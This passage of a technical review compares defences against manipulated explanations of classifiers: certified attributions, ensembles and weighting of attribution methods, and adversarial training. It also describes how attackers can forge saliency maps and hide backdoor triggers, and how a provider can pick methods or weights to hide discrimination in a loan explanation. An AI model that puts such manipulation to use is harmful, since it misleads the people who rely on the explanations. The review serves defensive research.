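The guarantee covers explanation-preserving attacks, in which an attacker changes the label and tries to hide the cause. If the attacker alters at most a given number of words and the label changes, at least a certain number of the altered words must be among the highest-scoring words. This holds because an altered word can affect only the subsets that contain it. When the classifier hides 80% of the words, each altered word appears in only 20% of the subsets. To change the result, the attacker needs votes for the new label from many of those subsets, and each such vote raises the altered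 word's score.

Wang and Jia's proof ensures that the explanation reveals the alteration. This is nearly the opposite of the other certificates, which keep a map from changing. Wang and Jia point out that most earlier proofs deal with attacks that keep the prediction, and they describe theirs as the first to cover attacks that change it. Their proof doesn't apply when an attacker distorts the explanation without changing the prediction.

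In tests on film reviews altered to change the label, removing the 10% of words that EnsembleSHAP scored highest changed the label again in 98% of cases, compared with 85% for Shapley values and 28% for LIME. When the attacker had planted a backdoor, EnsembleSHAP's five highest-scoring words included 89% of the trigger words, compared with 49% for Shapley values. These comparisons are biased towards EnsembleSHAP because Wang and Jia, to save time, computed the other explanations for the underlying classifier, not for the vote.

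The guaranteed share of altered words falls as the attacker changes more of them and rises as the explanation lists more words. A defender can use this protection only by deploying the voting model, so a company that wants to explain an ordinary image classifier would first have to replace it.

### Different methods or different copies

The table compares the main forms of averaging. The compute figures come from the experiments described above, and a "map" means one run of an attribution method.

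| Defence | Cost per input | Attack it addresses | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three methods | 3 maps | Changes the map, keeps the label | No useful limit on the attacker |
| SmoothGrad | 10 to 50 maps | Changes the map, keeps the label | Gradual change of the exact average, but no useful top-k guarantee |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | 8,192 maps | Changes the map, keeps the label | Minimum top-k overlap for tiny changes |
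| Pixel certificates | 100 maps | Changes the map, keeps the label | Which pixels stay in or out of the top K% for tiny changes |
| XGNNCert | About 70 maps | Changes a few edges of a graph | The label and a minimum number of explanatory edges |
| EnsembleSHAP | Votes the model already needs | Changes the label, hides the cause | A minimum number of altered features among the top scores |

For an ordinary image classifier, averaging different methods needs less computation than any of these defences except β-smoothing, but it has the weakest theoretical support. None of the works above certifies such an average. It could be certified, because Levine and colleagues' theorem holds for any map with bounded scores, and the mean of several bounded maps is also bounded. A defender could average three methods on every noisy copy, mark the top pixels in each average and count how often each pixel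 is marked. With 8,192 copies, this would take 24,576 maps per image. The guarantee would come from the noise, so it would hold whether or not the methods differed.

Pixel certificates would take less computation. If two of three methods are each guaranteed to keep a pixel in their top $K$ percent, a majority vote among the three is guaranteed to keep it too. This would require 300 maps, and the chance of a false guarantee would be at most 0.3%.

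The choice of methods would then matter a lot. Of the three methods in Rieger and Hansen's average, only LRP had many certified pixels in Anani and colleagues' test on ResNet-18, so almost no pixel would have the two certified votes it needs. RISE and LRP would make a better pair, but a defender who needs a guarantee could use either one alone, because each already has its own certificates.

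## Choosing which explanations to combine and how to weight them

Averaging the maps weights every method equally, so a poor method counts as much as a good one. A defender could drop the poor methods or give them less weight, but would first have to identify them without a correct map to compare against.

### Dropping the weaker methods

Rieger and Hansen substituted human judgement for a correct heatmap. They used 90 photographs on which ten people had marked the regions they found important, and compared each heatmap with the markings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they highlight entirely different pixels.

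| Explanation | ResNet101 | ResNet50 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| AGG-Mean, all methods | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| AGG-Var, all methods | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Mean of SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

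The mean of the two best methods beat the mean of all five on every network. Averaging raised the score of the five from about 0.52, the average of their individual scores, to 0.64, and that of the pair from about 0.62 to 0.68. The five gained more, but not enough to make up for the low scores of the three weak methods.

AGG-Var, which lowers the score of pixels on which the methods disagree, made up half the difference on the two ResNets and beat the pair on VGG19, without anyone having to decide which methods are weak. These gaps are small, though, and the standard errors could be almost as large as 0.05.

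The pair of explanations also had an unfair advantage, because Rieger and Hansen picked it after seeing the scores on the same 90 photographs. People also tend to mark whole objects, which favours smooth, coarse maps whatever the network relied on. For example, if a classifier recognises horses by a watermark, a good map should disagree with the human markings.

None of this shows that the pair would resist an attack, since the average that Rieger and Hansen attacked contained neither method.

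### Weighting for stability or simplicity

A defender can also choose weights by a criterion that needs no human markings. Bhatt and colleagues try to minimise a map's average sensitivity to small changes in the input. With two methods, they look for the weight $w$ on the first that makes the combined map change least. The combined map can't be more sensitive on average than the map from the steadier method, since all the weight could go to that method.

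They conclude that the best choice always puts all the weight on one explanation, which would make combining pointless. But they reach this conclusion by minimising an upper bound on the combined explanation's sensitivity, the weighted average of the two individual sensitivities. That bound is a straight line in $w$, so it is lowest at one end of the range, while the sensitivity itself can be lowest at a value in between.

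Suppose a small change to the input moves method A's map by 1 and method B's map by 2, in unrelated directions. The combined map then moves by $\sqrt{w^2 + 4(1-w)^2}$:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Movement of the combined map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

The plain mean is less steady than A alone, but a mixture of 80% A and 20% B is steadier than either. If the two movements have a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more, A should get all the weight. Choosing weights only for low sensitivity is also dangerous, because a constant map would receive all the weight.

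Bhatt and colleagues also combine maps to reduce their complexity, which they measure as the entropy of the features' shares of total importance. This entropy is zero when one feature has all the importance and highest when all features are equally important. A plain mean can increase complexity. If one method gives two features the scores $(-1, 0)$ and another gives them $(0, 1)$, each map has zero complexity, but their mean, $(-0.5, 0.5)$, has the maximum for two features.

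They propose two algorithms. The first moves between the individual maps and their mean, changing one feature at a time and only when that lowers the complexity. The second repeatedly mixes pairs of maps and keeps the simplest mixture it finds. For one handwritten digit, the simplest single map had a complexity of 3.69, equivalent to about 40 equally important pixels. The first algorithm reduced this to the equivalent of 36 pixels and the second to 25.

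Mixing two maps whose scores are all positive cannot produce a map simpler than both. The second algorithm can therefore improve on the simplest individual map only where positive and negative scores cancel, so it would gain nothing from heatmaps that show only the size of each score. It could also help an attacker, because it would favour a method whose map the attacker had concentrated on a few irrelevant pixels.

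Their last proposal explains a record by averaging the Shapley values of the closest training records, with more weight on nearer ones. The table compares this with ordinary Shapley values on census, flower and hospital data.

| Data | Average sensitivity, ordinary / neighbours | Maximum sensitivity, ordinary / neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 0.16 / 0.07 | 0.68 / 0.52 |
| Iris (flowers) | 0.22 / 0.13 | 1.20 / 1.18 |
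| MIMIC (hospital) | 0.47 / 0.31 | 0.83 / 0.72 |

The average fell by between 34% and 56%, but the maximum, which matters more against an attacker, fell by only 2% to 24%. The maximum covers only nearby real records, so a deliberate search could find worse inputs.

### Choosing new weights for every image

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, choose the weights separately for each image. For stability, they solve

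$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\Big\lVert \sum_i \omega_i\,\big(\phi^i(x) - \phi^i(x+\varepsilon)\big)\Big\rVert^2 \quad\text{with } \omega_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \omega_i = 1$$

Here $\phi^i(x)$ is the map from method $i$, $\omega_i$ is its weight and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. In practice they add noise to the image 50 times, compute every method's map each time, and choose the weights that make the combined map change least.

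A second objective is faithfulness to the model. It minimises the squared difference between the total importance the map gives to a random fifth of the image and the fall in the class score when that area is blurred. A third objective is the sum of the first two. All three are quadratic in the weights, so standard software can find the global minimum.

Decker and colleagues prove two guarantees. One extends the error inequality for AGG-Mean to unequal weights, so the combination is never worse than the weighted average of its members. The other limits how much they lose by using only $m$ random samples to choose among $k$ methods. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the chosen weights miss the best possible value of the objective by at most

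$$C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16k/\delta)}{m}}$$

The constant $C$ is at least five times the largest squared error that any method can have on a single sample. For seven methods, 50 samples and 95% confidence, the limit is therefore at least 3.9 times the largest possible error, so it guarantees nothing. At least 770 samples are needed to make the limit informative. The evidence that 50 samples are enough comes from experiments.

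The next table shows average sensitivity to random noise on 500 ImageNet photographs, where lower is better. VarGrad scores pixels by how much their gradients vary across noisy copies of the image.

| Network | Steadiest single method | Plain mean | Stability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.515 (guided backpropagation) | 0.596 | 0.424 |
| AlexNet | 0.430 (guided backpropagation) | 0.480 | 0.349 |
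| ResNet18 | 0.483 (guided backpropagation) | 0.529 | 0.410 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.747 (VarGrad) | 0.586 | 0.505 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.554 (VarGrad) | 0.663 | 0.473 |

The stability weights beat the plain mean by 14% to 29% and also beat each individual method. The plain mean was less stable than the best individual method on four of the five networks, and its faithfulness error was higher than the best individual method's on all five. Weights chosen for faithfulness gave the lowest faithfulness error on all five networks.

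Guided backpropagation contributes a lot to this stability. When Decker and colleagues added methods one at a time on ResNet18, sensitivity was 0.52 with two methods, dropped to 0.43 when they added guided backpropagation, and fell only to 0.41 with all seven. The stability weights also gave a lower faithfulness error than the plain mean on ResNet18 (2.97 against 3.16, with zeros in place of the blur). This suggests that the combined map isn't stable only because it is uninformative, even though guided backpropagation's maps hardly depend on the network's weights.

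The best weights varied so much between images that many methods got almost no weight for some and almost all of it for others. They also differed between networks, so a defender can't find good weights once and reuse them. Choosing stability weights took 7.5 to 37 seconds per image on a graphics card, because every method has to explain every noisy copy of the image.

### An average that scored between its members

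Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, combined explanations of three different models on tabular data. Each of their five datasets has between 9 and 16 features and two classes. They trained three models on each dataset and explained each model in its own way:

- A k-nearest-neighbours model (k-NN) gives a record the commonest class among the most similar training records. A feature scores highly if it separates the record from the nearest records of the other class more than from those of its own class.
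- For a random forest, a feature's score depends on how mixed the classes were at the points where the trees split on it, with trees that voted against the final prediction counting in the opposite direction.
- For a neural network, they used DeepLIFT.

They scaled the three lists of scores to the same length and took the plain mean. If one model predicted the opposite class, they first reversed the signs of its scores.

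The robustness score compares the explanation of each record with the explanations of up to 100 slightly altered versions of it. In each version, every number moves about 5% of the way towards its value in a typical record from a nearby cluster, and each category has a 5% chance of switching to that record's value. Versions that change any model's prediction are excluded. The score is the average rank correlation between the original explanation and those of the remaining versions, as a percentage.

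| Data | k-NN | Random forest | Neural network | Average of the three scores | Combined explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 61.1 | 88.7 | 85.0 | 78.3 | 74.6 |
| Bank | 52.3 | 73.5 | 78.7 | 68.2 | 65.8 |
| HELOC | 71.0 | 80.6 | 84.2 | 78.6 | 77.9 |
| Cancer | 83.3 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 87.6 | 84.9 |
| White wine | 69.6 | 66.6 | 93.0 | 76.4 | 66.7 |

The combined explanation always scored between its best and worst members. It scored below the members' average on all five datasets, and on the wine data it barely beat the worst member, although Vascotto and colleagues describe it as acting like an average.

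When stability is measured by rank correlation, an average of several explanation methods can be less stable than any of them. Averaging methods that disagree brings the features' scores close together, and small changes can then reorder them. Suppose one method gives three features the scores 3.1, 2 and 0.9, and another gives them 1, 2 and 3. The means are 2.05, 2 and 1.95. If a slight change to the record turns the first method's scores into 2.9, 2 and 1.1, both methods keep their rankings but the ranking of the mean reverses.

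Vascotto and colleagues cite their own earlier work for the claim that a combination can't be more robust than its members. That limit doesn't hold in general when robustness is measured by rank correlation. If a disturbance swaps the top two of three features in one explanation and the bottom two in another, each explanation's correlation with its original falls to 0.5, but the mean of the two can still rank the features in their original order.

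They accept the loss of robustness because the combination reflects three models. But someone who received a decision from the neural network needs to know why that network made it, and the other two models may have reached the same answer for different reasons.

### Random noise and a deliberate search

In Rieger and Hansen's attack on images, the average of several explanation methods resisted manipulation better than any of the methods it combined. The table compares that result with the others. *MESD* also tests an equal mixture of SHAP and LIME, and measures how unevenly explanation stability is spread across demographic groups.

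| Work | Disturbance | Measure | Result of combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and Hansen | A search for pixels that produce a false map | Movement towards the false map | Plain mean better than every member |
| Bhatt and colleagues | Real records near the original | Distance the explanation moves | Neighbours' average steadier than Shapley values alone |
| Decker and colleagues | Random noise | Squared distance the map moves | Plain mean better than every member on one network of five, stability weights on all five |
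| Vascotto and colleagues | Small random moves towards typical records | Rank correlation with the original | Plain mean between its members on all five datasets |
| *MESD* | Random noise and missing features | Gap in stability between groups | Equal mixture between its members |

Only Rieger and Hansen test their method against an attacker who searches for a bad case. Vascotto and colleagues say they study disturbances without an adversary. Decker and colleagues mention malicious manipulation as a motivation but test only noise.

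The type of disturbance probably explains much of the difference. An attacker may need conflicting pixel changes to manipulate different methods at once. Random noise has no target, so this conflict doesn't arise, and averaging helps only if the changes the noise causes in the methods' maps happen to cancel.

The studies also measure change differently. Rieger and Hansen count only movement towards the attacker's target, whereas Vascotto and colleagues count any change in the ranking. Also, three related methods applied to one network are likely to agree more on the original input than explanations of three unrelated models do. This agreement helps an average keep its pattern.

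Robustness to random noise is weak evidence of resistance to an attack, especially for images. Decker and colleagues add noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to every colour value. With 150,528 values per image, the total change has a Euclidean length of about 22, but very little of it points in any particular direction. If one direction were especially damaging to the map, the furthest that any of 200 random samples moved the image in that direction would typically be only about 0.16. An attacker allowed the same total change could move it 22, or about 140 times as far. Their "maximum sensitivity" is the largest change in the map among 200 such samples, so it doesn't measure the worst an attacker could do.

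Weights that suit random noise can even help an attacker. Imagine an input with 10,000 values and two methods. Method A's map moves only when one particular combination of values changes, but then moves ten times as far as the input. Method B's map always moves exactly as far as the input. For a change of size 1, if the two maps move in unrelated directions, the results are:

| Explanation | Typical movement under random noise | Largest movement an attacker can cause |
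|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.1 | 10 |
| Method B | 1 | 1 |
| Plain mean | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Weights that minimise movement under noise (99% A) | 0.1 | 9.9 |

Noise rarely produces the combination of input changes that affects method A, so the optimiser gives almost all the weight to A, even though it is the easiest method to attack. A defender should choose weights using images from an actual attack, then test those weights on new attacks against the weighted map.

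Choosing new weights for every image adds a risk, because the altered image would determine its own weights. An attacker might manipulate one map and make it look steady enough to receive nearly all the weight. Nobody appears to have tried this attack, and it could be difficult because noise tends to undo a manipulation, as Dombrowski and colleagues found with SmoothGrad.

### Steering an explanation through the choice of methods

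The person who chooses the methods and weights may also be the one with something to hide. Suppose a bank explains a refused loan with two methods, A and B, applied to an honest copy of its model:

| Explanation | Gender | Income | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Method B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 80% A, 20% B | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Plain mean | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
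| 20% A, 80% B | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

The bank can rank gender first, second or last without changing the model or the applicant's data. Requiring equal weights doesn't prevent this. If the bank adds a third method whose scores are nearly the same as B's, the plain mean gives gender 0.23 and again ranks it last. The bank can't push gender below 0.10 with these methods, because a weighted mean always lies between the lowest and highest scores it combines.

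Such choices would look normal, because practitioners have no agreed way to settle disagreements between methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. In a separate study with 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses about how to resolve disagreements were either arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or admissions of not knowing what to do.

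*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways to exploit this freedom. A provider can switch to another method, change a method's settings, or rerun a randomized method until it gives a convenient answer. Each result is still technically correct. The paper shows that, for one refused applicant in a credit dataset, a provider could make any feature appear in the explanation by switching algorithms. Hiding discrimination is the best-known motive, but the paper also lists avoiding blame and increasing profit.

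A formula for the weights limits this freedom only if the provider has to fix it in advance. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give an example using counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant what would have changed the decision. A woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. Under the rule "change as few features as possible", the best explanation is that she would have succeeded as a man earning €3,000 more. But the provider can look at all the options first and then announce a different rule, the smallest overall distance, which makes the best explanation a permanent job, €1,000 more income and one more year of age. The two options are almost equally distant (1.04 and 1.03), and both rules are standard.

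A provider could do the same with Decker and colleagues' weights by choosing between stability and faithfulness after seeing both maps. It could also choose the noise level and the list of methods. In *MESD*, the user may set the weights of SHAP and LIME. SHAP alone gives the highest unfairness score, so a firm could report a lower score by moving weight to LIME.

Detecting this afterwards is hard. Hinns and colleagues found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure often couldn't tell selected explanations from ordinary ones, because the variation among valid explanations was larger than the change in quality caused by selection. They recommend standard, reproducible procedures rather than reliance on detection. Their experiments did not involve heatmaps, but an ensemble offers the same kind of freedom to choose. Agreement between methods isn't a safe check either, since *Reckoning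 with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats how much methods disagree as something developers can adjust when training a model.

Protecting against a dishonest provider can conflict with protecting against an outside attacker. Keeping the weights secret or changing them at random makes it harder for an attacker to tailor an image to a particular combination, but it also lets the provider pick a favourable result. An auditor with access to the model can avoid this by choosing the methods and weights independently, before seeing any of the maps.

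## Training the model to resist, compared with combining explanations

An ensemble leaves the model unchanged. The main alternative is to train the model so that small alterations to an image no longer change its saliency map much. *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach against a much better-equipped attacker than the one used to test the averaged map.

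### Attacking one's own model

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it. For each batch of images, a search finds small changes that increase the model's error, and the developer then adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered images correctly:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

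Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label, $\delta$ for the change to the image, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the training error. No pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The formula contains no saliency map, so it doesn't explicitly reward stable explanations.

Hahnemann and colleagues compared three ordinary versions of adversarial training. PGD-AT trains on the attacked images. TRADES trains on the clean images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the predicted probabilities. MART trains on the attacked images and adds a similar penalty, weighted more heavily when the model gives the correct class a low probability.

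Each version also has an explanation-aware extension, marked with an X, that penalises changes in the map. The simulated attacker can then manipulate the map as well as the label. RAR, an earlier defence designed for integrated gradients, works much like X-TRADES. Two other dedicated defences, ATEX and CRC, train on altered images without searching for the worst case. ATEX alters each image in directions where the class score is locally flat, and CRC alters it at random.

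All the tests used Grad-CAM maps of a small network, ResNet20, on CIFAR-10, and the attacks could change each image value by at most 8/255. Of the six attacks, one changed the label and ignored the map, and another changed the label while preserving the map. The other four were prediction-preserving and dual attacks, each in two versions, one that aimed for a map showing a square and one that moved the map as far as possible from the original. Each search that involved the map ran for 500 steps, and the researchers retuned its settings for every trained model.

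### Ordinary training did best in most tests

The table shows results for the attack that keeps the label unchanged and pushes the saliency map towards the square. A map counts as fooled if its distance from the square falls below a threshold based on the judgements of seven people. The X methods and RAR trained the model against this same attack. The last column gives the time for one pass through the training images on two graphics cards.

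| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Maps fooled | Correlation with the map before the attack | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0.02 | – |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.89 | 91 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.90 | 96 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.91 | 95 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 0.52 | 607 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.91 | 589 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0.70 | 606 |
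| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 0.43 | 612 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 0.50 | 757 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.53 | 120 |

The three ordinary methods stopped almost every attack, although they trained the model only on attacks against the label. When the attacker pushed the map as far as possible from the original, its correlation with the original was still 0.86 to 0.89, compared with −0.47 for the undefended model.

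Ordinary training was also faster, taking about 15 minutes for ten passes, while ATEX's 200 passes would take about 42 hours at the measured speed. The explanation-aware methods were slow because the simulated attacker needed 200 steps per image instead of 7 and had to compute the saliency map at every step.

Training the model to resist manipulation reduced its accuracy. Hahnemann and colleagues report a loss on clean images of 5 to 22 percentage points across the existing techniques. The three ordinary methods lost 12 to 17 points, which made their error rate two and a half to three times that of the undefended model. The loss probably depends on how hard the images are. In an early test on handwritten digits, Levine and colleagues trained a network to keep its gradient maps steady and saw little effect on accuracy.

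X-TRADES is an exception to the conclusion that explanation-aware training brings little or no benefit. It protected the map as well as ordinary training did and lost less than 4 points of accuracy. But when an attacker could change both the label and the map, its accuracy fell to 3%, and its map changed two to three times as much as the ordinary methods' maps, measured by mean squared error.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to ATEX and CRC. Their designers developed and tested them mainly on other attribution methods, and Hahnemann and colleagues did not retune the original settings for Grad-CAM.

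In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) view the use of explanations in training more favourably. Their simulated attacks target only the label, but their method penalises the resulting changes in the Grad-CAM map and rewards maps that cover meaningful regions. They report 37% higher accuracy under attack than competing methods, with 16% more training time. The small increase in training time makes sense, because the simulated attacker doesn't optimise against the map. However, their headline figures measure accuracy, not resistance to map forgery. When Hahnemann and colleagues added map penalties to PGD-AT and TRADES in a similar way, accuracy fell on both clean and attacked images.

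### Attacks and target maps not seen in training

A defence is more useful if the defender doesn't have to guess what the attacker wants. Ordinary adversarial training meets this standard on Grad-CAM, since its protection for the maps came entirely from training on attacks on labels. The explanation-aware methods also did well after training on attacks that change the label and preserve the map, with at most 0.2% of attacks aimed at the square succeeding.

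Training on attacks that keep the label worked badly for every explanation-aware method except X-TRADES. One possible reason is that training a model to resist label changes is what protects the saliency map, and these attacks provide almost none of that training because they push the image towards its correct label.

To test whether models could resist target maps they had not seen in training, the researchers trained them against dual attacks that highlighted one half of the image, then attacked them with the opposite half as the target. The attacks succeeded on no more than 1% of the maps, whichever half the model had trained on.

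The protection is less helpful when the attacker wants to change the label and keep the map. Under this attack, the ordinary methods labelled 31% to 38% of the images correctly, compared with none for the undefended model. Many labels still changed while the maps kept a correlation of 0.88 to 0.89 with the originals, so an analyst looking for an odd map would often have found nothing suspicious, as Noppel and Wressnegger had warned.

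### How a smoother model steadies its maps

Hahnemann and colleagues say that the reason for their result remains unclear. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training makes the model's function smoother. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, show how smoothness limits an attack on gradient maps. They extend the earlier curvature bound to attacks that slightly change the output:

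$$\lVert \nabla g(x) - \nabla g(x_{adv})\rVert \;\le\; H^{*} L$$

$L$ is the length of a path from the original image to the altered one. $H^*$ is the largest overall size of the second derivatives of the class score $g$, which measure how fast the gradient changes.

A developer can adjust the weight $w$ and sharpness $\beta$ of a single softplus unit. The unit's second derivative is at most $\beta w^2/4$, which is 10 when $w = 2$ and $\beta = 10$. Halving $\beta$ reduces this limit to 5, while halving $w$ instead reduces it to 2.5. For a deep network, the limit contains products of the sizes of all the weight matrices, so it can fall much faster when the weights shrink.

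This leads to three measures:

- Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.
- Softplus activations with a small $\beta$ replace the ReLUs throughout training, not just when computing the map.
- A curvature penalty adds the squared size of the second derivatives to the training error.

Computing the penalty exactly would take one backward pass per input value. Dombrowski and colleagues instead estimate it by measuring how fast the gradient changes in a random direction, which takes only two passes.

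They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and compared gradient maps before and after adding random noise of 2.5% of the pixel range.

| Network | Accuracy | Correlation between maps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| ReLU with weight decay | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| Softplus (β = 10) with weight decay | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| The same, with a weak curvature penalty | 88.2% | 0.73 |
| The same, with a penalty 100 times stronger | 86.5% | 0.88 |

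These networks became more stable without losing accuracy relative to the untreated network, a much better tradeoff than adversarial training offered. But their stability was tested against random noise rather than a deliberate attack. The penalty also reduces curvature only at the training images, while the bound depends on the maximum curvature anywhere along the attacker's path.

The benefit extended beyond plain gradients. With all three measures, the correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients, from 0.78 to 0.94 for guided backpropagation and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP. Training a smoother model may therefore improve every explanation method in an ensemble at once.

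### Sparser maps are not always steadier

Adversarial training also makes gradient maps sparser, with the importance concentrated in fewer pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, attribute this to the usual limit on the attacker, who can change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. Such changes can shift the score by about $\epsilon\sum_i|\partial f/\partial x_i|$, so training against this attacker favours a small sum of absolute gradients.

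Suppose two classes differ by 2 in one feature and by 1 in another, and a linear model must separate their scores by 2. The weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.4)$ both do this. An attacker who can change each feature by up to $\epsilon$ can move the score by $\epsilon$ with the first pair and $1.2\epsilon$ with the second, so adversarial training favors the first pair, which ignores the weaker feature. Weight decay favors the second pair because its squared weights add up to 0.8, compared with 1 for the first.

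Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the data and the network grow, and the permitted attack and the weight decay shrink at matched rates, training selects, from the best possible classifiers, one that minimises the average sum of absolute gradients plus a measure of complexity. The theorem covers only a close variant of standard adversarial training. In experiments with much deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, stronger adversarial training also gave sparser gradients. As the theory would suggest, weight decay and training against attacks of limited Euclidean size did not have this effect.

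Sparsity doesn't make a map hard to manipulate. The gradient of $\max(a, b)$ is as sparse as possible, with absolute values that sum to 1, but it is easily reversed. The absolute values also sum to 1 for the gradient of the mean $(a+b)/2$, so an attacker can move the outputs of the two functions equally far, but the mean's map never changes.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training had mixed effects. On CIFAR-10, it raised the Gini index of gradient maps, a measure of how concentrated the scores are, from 0.49 to 0.68. The maps also changed less under input noise. But relative output stability, which divides the change in the map by the change in the model's outputs, worsened from 2.33 to 2.55. Adversarial training makes the outputs change less, which can raise this ratio even if the maps don't change more.

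Bhusal and colleagues add a layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The layer improved the ratio from 13.12 to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST, but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. Their theoretical argument for smoothness uses a single-layer model whose gradient can change in scale but not in pattern, so it can't explain how training would stop an attacker from rearranging the map.

### Retraining or combining

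The table compares the averaged map with ordinary adversarial training.

| | Averaged map | Ordinary adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training | None | Ten passes, with several attack steps per image |
| Cost of each explanation | One map per method | One map |
| Effect on accuracy | None | 12 to 17 points lower on CIFAR-10 |
| Access needed | The finished model | Training data and the right to replace the model |
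| Altered image, same label | Map moved less than single maps, but still substantially | Grad-CAM map almost never reached the target |
| Altered image, new label, map also controlled | Label unprotected | 31% to 38% accuracy under attack, up from 0% |
| Tampered model | Fails if the supplier prepared for every method | Not tested |

The evidence for training is stronger, because the attacker in its tests had a fixed limit on the image change, more suitable settings and a chance to adapt to each defence. But the results of the two approaches can't be compared directly, because Rieger and Hansen attacked detailed pixel maps of VGG-16, while the training tests used ResNet20's Grad-CAM maps, which start as a grid of only 8 × 8 scores. Larger networks and more detailed maps may be harder to protect.

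The choice often depends on who controls the model. A hospital that develops its own classifier can retrain it, though the additional wrong labels might harm more patients than manipulated maps would. An auditor examining a bank's model can't use this defence, because a retrained copy is a different model and its maps may not describe the one the bank uses. The bank could retrain the model itself, but a dishonest bank has no reason to make its own tampering harder.

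A developer could use both defences together, but no published study appears to have tested this as of December 2026. Hahnemann and colleagues point out that a defender can choose several explanation methods, perhaps at random, and that the attacker must then anticipate the choice, but they tested only Grad-CAM. Dombrowski and colleagues cite Rieger and Hansen's average as earlier work but don't apply it to their smoothed networks.

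Combining the two approaches is promising in principle. An averaged map can't change more than its members do on average, so training that makes each member more stable also lowers the limit on how much the average can change. An ensemble could add little in the Grad-CAM test above, because ordinary training had already reduced the attacker's success to 0.3% or less. A more informative experiment would attack an adversarially trained network's pixel-level maps, both individually and averaged, with the same limit on how much the image can change.
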